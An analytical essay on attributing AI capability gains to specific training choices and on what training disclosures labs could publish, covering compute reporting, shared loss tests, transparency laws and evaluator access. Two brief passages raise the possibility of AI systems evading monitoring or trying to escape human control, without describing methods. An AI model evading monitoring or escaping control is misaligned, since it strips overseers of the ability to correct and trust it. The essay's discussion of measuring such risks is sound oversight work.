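A model's description of itself is weak evidence of how it was trained. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which some took as proof that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. DeepSeek may have done so, but the model could also have picked up the phrase from ordinary web pages, which by then included many ChatGPT conversations.

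A model generates statements about itself the same way it generates other text, without access to a record of its training runs. Its answer may come from web pages about older models, from fine-tuning examples that give it a name, or from hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation. Editing those instructions can change the answer even if the weights stay the same. A model's statements about its size, base model or training method are therefore very weak evidence.

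Recitation tests and questions about dated events are more useful, because they don't depend on the model's description of itself.

### Turning a fact into a cause

Even a true statement about training can lead to an untested explanation. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI used GPT-4o's base for all its recent flagship models, then conclude that post-training and more RL compute "alone" drove 18 months of gains. The claim about the base is doubtful for GPT-5.2. Even if it were right, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because models with the same base could also have gained from newer text in mid-training, longer answers and better scaffolds. Kourabi and Patel themselves later write that OpenAI feeds the data it buys back into mid-training, and that this improves performance "across the board".

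ryan_greenblatt was more cautious in making a similar claim about o3. He thought RL caused most of the improvement from o1 to o3, but called this a guess. He cited an OpenAI chart showing that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, and mentioned that OpenAI had probably also changed the base model to GPT-4.1. Quoting only his conclusion would leave out the information readers need to judge it.

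People can also make the same mistake in favour of pretraining. When a company releases a model with a new base, they often credit the base with the whole gain, although the company has usually changed the post-training too. New base models are a good explanation for the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, but a weaker one for the rise in its benchmark scores, which was no faster than before.

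## What labs would have to disclose

Many disputes about how companies trained their models continue only because the companies keep a few facts private, some of which would take almost no effort to publish. The table lists possible disclosures, starting with the easiest, and the confound each would remove when comparing an old model with a new one.

| Disclosure | Cost to the lab | Confound it removes |
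|---|---|---|
| Which models share a base model, and what training each added to it | A sentence or two | A hidden change in pretraining |
| Training compute for each model, split by stage | Very little, since labs already track it | Extra compute mistaken for better methods |
| Both models' scores at fixed inference budgets and in a common scaffold | Some testing | Longer answers and better software |
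| Base-model loss on a shared test set | A small test, and some help to rivals | Changes made after pretraining, and differences between tokenizers |
| Scores after each training stage | Tests of saved versions, and a partial view of the recipe | The combined effect of several stages |
| Ablations with several seeds | From about $100,000 for one small run to hundreds of millions for a leading model | Other changes made at the same time, and chance differences between runs |
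| Data composition at each stage | Legal risk and the loss of an advantage over rivals | Better text, distillation and test material in the training data |

The argument over GPT-5.2 could have ended if OpenAI had said whether GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 started from the same weights, and how much further training each had. The amount of further training matters because analysts disagree about what counts as a new base model.

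Most of these disclosures are useful only if they cover both models, since a compute figure for the new model alone doesn't show how much compute grew. But the company doesn't always have to reveal absolute levels. It could say, for example, that the new model used three times as much pretraining compute as the old one. That ratio is the number needed for attribution, and rivals would learn less from it than from the totals.

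### The case for publishing training compute

In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article for the statistics website Our World in Data, Bachler (2026) argues that companies should have to publish the compute behind each model, mainly because this would help with forecasting. Limits on chip factories, power supplies and political support could slow progress that comes mainly from compute, while better methods, which Bachler calls "know-how", have fewer physical limits.

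Outside estimates of compute are a poor substitute for disclosure because, as Bachler notes, Epoch AI's figures can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. In the regression on 809 models, 30 times more compute would raise a score from 50% to about 76%, so an error of that size could hide a very large gain or make one appear where there was none. Comparing two models also involves two estimates, which can be wrong in opposite directions.

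Many models have no estimate of training compute. Ritchie (2026), a co-author of the article, says in a shorter version, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, that half the models are missing from the site's chart for this reason. Most of these are frontier models, including almost every leading model of the past year. Ritchie adds that companies already have the numbers because regulators require them, and could publish them the same day.

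Working out which training decisions raised a model's scores requires more than the total training compute requested in the article. Two models could have the same total, say 5 × 10²⁵ operations, even if one company used 98% of it for pretraining and the other used half for reinforcement learning (RL).

A reader replied to Ritchie that companies count operations in different ways, which is a good reason to agree on a definition. Companies should count the operations that training needed, not those the chips could have performed, and should state the number format. They should include the operations used for the model's own attempts during RL, and list separately any compute they used to generate training data with other models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines already count synthetic data generation towards training compute. The reader also objected that an operation on an old chip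 isn't worth the same as one on a new system. That matters more for cost than for attribution, because the same calculation has much the same effect on a model whichever chip performs it.

Anthropic has published figures on compute, but they don't address which training decisions raised a model's benchmark scores. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the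 week of 13–20 July, and AI-driven research used about 12%.

Those shares show what the company was working on in one week, but not how much compute any model used or how much of that compute went to pretraining.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing has the same limitation. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development. At the AI Futures Project's 2025 rate, half of that sum would pay for about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 20 times the limit McCandlish gave for most of the year's Claude models. The filing is therefore consistent with almost any plausible size of training run.

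### A shared test for base models

oaoage reports that only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves can be compared, because the two labs measured loss on different private code. Even the slopes depend on the text used for the measurement. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that OpenAI's essays name no outside body to check the figures.

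The effect of the tokenizer is simple to remove, because the number of bytes in a file is the same for every model. Testers can report

bits per byte = total loss on the file / (number of bytes × ln 2).

In the earlier example, two models had the same total loss of 90 on a file, but their average losses per token were 0.90 and 1.00 because their tokenizers split the file into different numbers of tokens. If the file has 400 bytes, both models score 90 / (400 × 0.693) ≈ 0.32 bits per byte.

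The AI company Magic used this unit to compare its models with open base models from other developers. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* gives 0.619 for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 0.710 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and reports that Magic's recipe is 15 to 127 times as compute-efficient as the four models tested. The unit removes the effect of the tokenizer, but the results still depend on the test text, which Magic chose.

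A shared test would therefore need new text from several sources, such as code, science and ordinary prose. An outside group would have to keep the text secret until every lab had finished training the models under test. The group would need only the probability that each base model gives to each correct token, so labs could keep their weights private. The group would still have to check that each lab had tested the right model.

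### Türkoğlu's rules for release reports

Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for reports on new models. The first five correspond to things he measured in his sample of 40 reports on open models.

| Rule | Reports that met it |
|---|---|
| Test each part presented as new with and without it, or say that nobody ran the test | 4 of the 28 that claimed something new |
| Report more than one run, or say that there was only one | 4 of 40 |
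| Rerun rival models under one setup, and mark any copied scores | 8 of 40 |
| Make the model available for outside testing, and report any outside results | 8 of 40 |
| Give the data mixture, the token count and the compute | 1 of 40 |
| Separate new parts from adopted ones, and give the origin and usual name of each adopted part | Not measured |
| Describe how the code differs from that of the most similar open model | Not measured |

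No report met more than three of the measured rules, and 24 met none. The counting was slightly stricter than the rules. The first rule allows a report to admit that it didn't test a claim, but only reports that tested every claim were counted as meeting it.

The 40 reports disclosed some items under the fifth rule more often than others: 29 gave the number of pretraining tokens, 12 gave the compute, and only 2 described the data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it. The last count is the least reliable because the language models that classified the reports often gave different answers for that item.

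The OLMoE and Mistral 7B reports are useful in different ways. The OLMoE report, one of the four that test every claim, gives a table of its data, the token count (5.133 trillion) and the hardware for the run (256 H100 chips for about ten days), but not the number of runs that support the results. For its report on Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, Mistral reran the rival models in its own testing system. The report also mentions an independent human evaluation but omits data, tokens and compute. An outsider can therefore trust Mistral's comparison more than most but has little chance of explaining the results.

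Closed labs could follow several of these rules without revealing their methods. When a lab hasn't tested a claim, Türkoğlu asks it to include at least one sentence saying so. This takes no compute, though he accepts that it makes the claim look weaker. A lab can also name what it is withholding, so that readers at least know which confounds remain.

### What the law requires now

The European Union and California both require AI developers to disclose information about training. Regulators receive most of the information that would help with attribution, and the public receives much less.

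| Requirement | Who receives it | Use for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | High, but outsiders can't see it |
| EU AI Act, summary of training data | The public | Low |
| California's SB 53, report on a new frontier model | The public | Low |
| California's AB 2013, summary of training data | The public | Low in practice |

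The AI Act's technical documentation covers a model's design, number of parameters, training methods, data, training time and compute. With those details for two successive models, a regulator could check whether the new one was larger or was trained with more compute. Companies that build products on a model get a shorter set of documents.

The public summary of training data is much less precise. The European Commission's template lets a company choose one of three ranges for the amount of text. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the top one covers everything above that. A company could double its pretraining text from 15 to 30 trillion tokens without changing its answer.

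SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophic risks. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and RL. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, and must send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. The law doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they used to train a model. If McCandlish's statement is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with too little compute for the publication requirements to apply.

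AB 2013 looks more promising as written. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, says it requires a high-level summary covering twelve categories, including how the developer acquired and filtered the data and whether any of it is synthetic. Developers must also disclose when they collected the data and when they first used each dataset. Exact dates could help outsiders distinguish newer text from a new pretraining run.

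Early disclosures haven't been very specific. According to Orr, OpenAI's disclosure said that its data came from public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human labelling and users. That description would fit most leading models, so it can't explain why one scores higher than another.

Orr argues that even a full list of contents would leave out the decisions that produced the dataset, such as which pages a company's web crawler visits first. This matters for attribution too, because a list of sources would barely distinguish most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment, although the choice of dataset made a large difference. A useful disclosure would describe how the lab filtered the data, what share each kind of text made up and which training stage used each kind.

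The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, measures how much companies disclose voluntarily or by law. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. The researchers changed the questions and the list of companies between the two editions, so the drop doesn't reliably show that companies became more secretive. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque areas. Orr singles out how companies acquire data and what it contains.

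### Objections from the labs

Companies mainly object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. xAI challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. Orr reports that a federal court in California rejected the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to say little, since a detailed list of sources could become evidence against them.

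This objection is strong for data recipes, because a detailed account of how a company filters its text could let a rival copy the method. It is weaker for most of the easier disclosures. For example, a rival who knew the total compute behind a model would have a sense of its scale but wouldn't know how to build it.

Loss figures fall between the two. Pachocki judged that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the help to competitors. Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later, which Kaplan described as responding in kind. A company that publishes alone may give up some of its advantage, but it gives up less if its rivals also publish. Mowshowitz has called on Google and the other frontier labs to follow.

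Cost is a good objection to full-scale ablations. To separate the effects of two changes, a company has to train models with neither change, each change alone, and both, and three seeds for each combination would take 12 runs. Those runs would cost $1.2 million for an 8-billion-parameter model, at Allen-Zhu's estimate of $100,000 each, and $2.4 billion for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, at about $200 million each.

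Türkoğlu doesn't expect every team to repeat full pretraining runs. Labs could instead publish the smaller experiments they already use to choose a recipe, ideally at several sizes. They could also repeat only the later training stages, starting from one base model, which costs less as long as post-training remains smaller than pretraining.

Companies can also manipulate a published figure, especially if regulators set limits on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss could be terrible even though it was good at everything else. If one token in a hundred contained a Z and the model gave each of those a probability of e^−20, they alone would add

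0.01 × 20 = 0.2

to the average loss. That is more than the whole difference between GPT-4o and OpenAI's best unreleased model.

Compute figures have a similar weakness. A company could keep a model's reported compute below a limit by generating the training data with a much larger model and leaving out the compute used to generate it.

These are stronger arguments against relying on one number than against publishing numbers at all. A lab would find it harder to manipulate loss, compute and benchmark scores together without leaving an inconsistency than to manipulate one of them. Kaplan also wants several measures, which according to oaoage cover overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those measures would help with safety, but working out which training decisions raised a model's scores would still require figures for each training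 stage.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a much more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would agree to let anyone see almost everything that an AI researcher can see, including training code and scaling curves, and run the same experiments. This would solve the central problem of attribution, because outsiders could train the missing comparison models themselves. It would also remove nearly every trade secret in the industry, and no government or company has agreed to it.

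### Confidential access for evaluators

A company that won't publish its figures can show them to someone it trusts. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed example. Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute only because it saw internal data.

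Access can also show when a company's public wording is misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

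METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but they thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This route let Anthropic redact what METR published, and the company removed most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check METR's reasoning or test another explanation against the same data.

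Keeping the underlying records private matters more for some claims than for others. An evaluator can confirm a compute total by a settled method, so readers lose little by not seeing the records. Explaining why progress sped up takes much more judgement, and another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar argument about safety. She writes that it is too early to rely on outside groups to "verify" companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She thinks the evidence itself should be public, because a field can't develop standards from opaque judgements. Attribution also lacks settled methods, since even researchers with complete data can disagree about how to divide a gain between causes.

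A better arrangement would combine the two routes, with the company publishing a short list of figures and evaluators confirming them from private records. If a figure was too sensitive, the evaluators could publish a ratio or a range instead. Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Several groups would help, especially if each could publish its own interpretation, but the plan won't solve the problem if the company can still redact most of the evidence.

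### Three numbers that would explain OpenAI's fall in loss

The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 shows how few figures an outsider might need. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.14. A change in measurement, more compute, a backlog of older improvements and new research could each explain some of it. OpenAI could separate most of these by publishing three numbers for each base model in the series:

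1. The loss in bits per byte on the same test code. If the steep fall disappears, the tokenizer caused it.
2. The compute used for pretraining. If it grew no faster in 2026 than before, faster growth in compute can't be the explanation.
3. The loss of a small model trained with the same recipe and data, using one fixed amount of compute for the whole series. The company would also give the date when each recipe was ready, because a recipe may have existed long before OpenAI used it in a large model.

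The third number is the most informative because it measures the effect of better methods and data with compute held fixed. Suppose the tokenizer makes no difference and the small model's loss is 0.10 lower with Astra's recipe than with o3's. If the newer recipe helps equally at both sizes, better methods and data account for 0.10 of the total fall of 0.14, and extra compute accounts for the other 0.04. If improvements worth 0.07 were ready before 2026, half of the total fall came from the backlog and 0.03 came from research during 2026.

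That division is approximate, since some improvements help large models more than small ones. OpenAI could reduce the error by training the small models at two or three sizes. It also needs to include recipes it developed but never used in a released model, or outsiders won't see the backlog.

OpenAI must already have the data for the first two numbers. It may have the third as well, because developers usually try a new recipe on small models first. If not, retraining an 8-billion-parameter model with ten recipes would cost about $1 million.

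Some disputes would remain even with the three numbers. A large backlog would show that OpenAI had better methods than its released models used, but not what caused the delay. If most of the improvement came from research in 2026, outsiders would still not know how much of that research AI systems had done.
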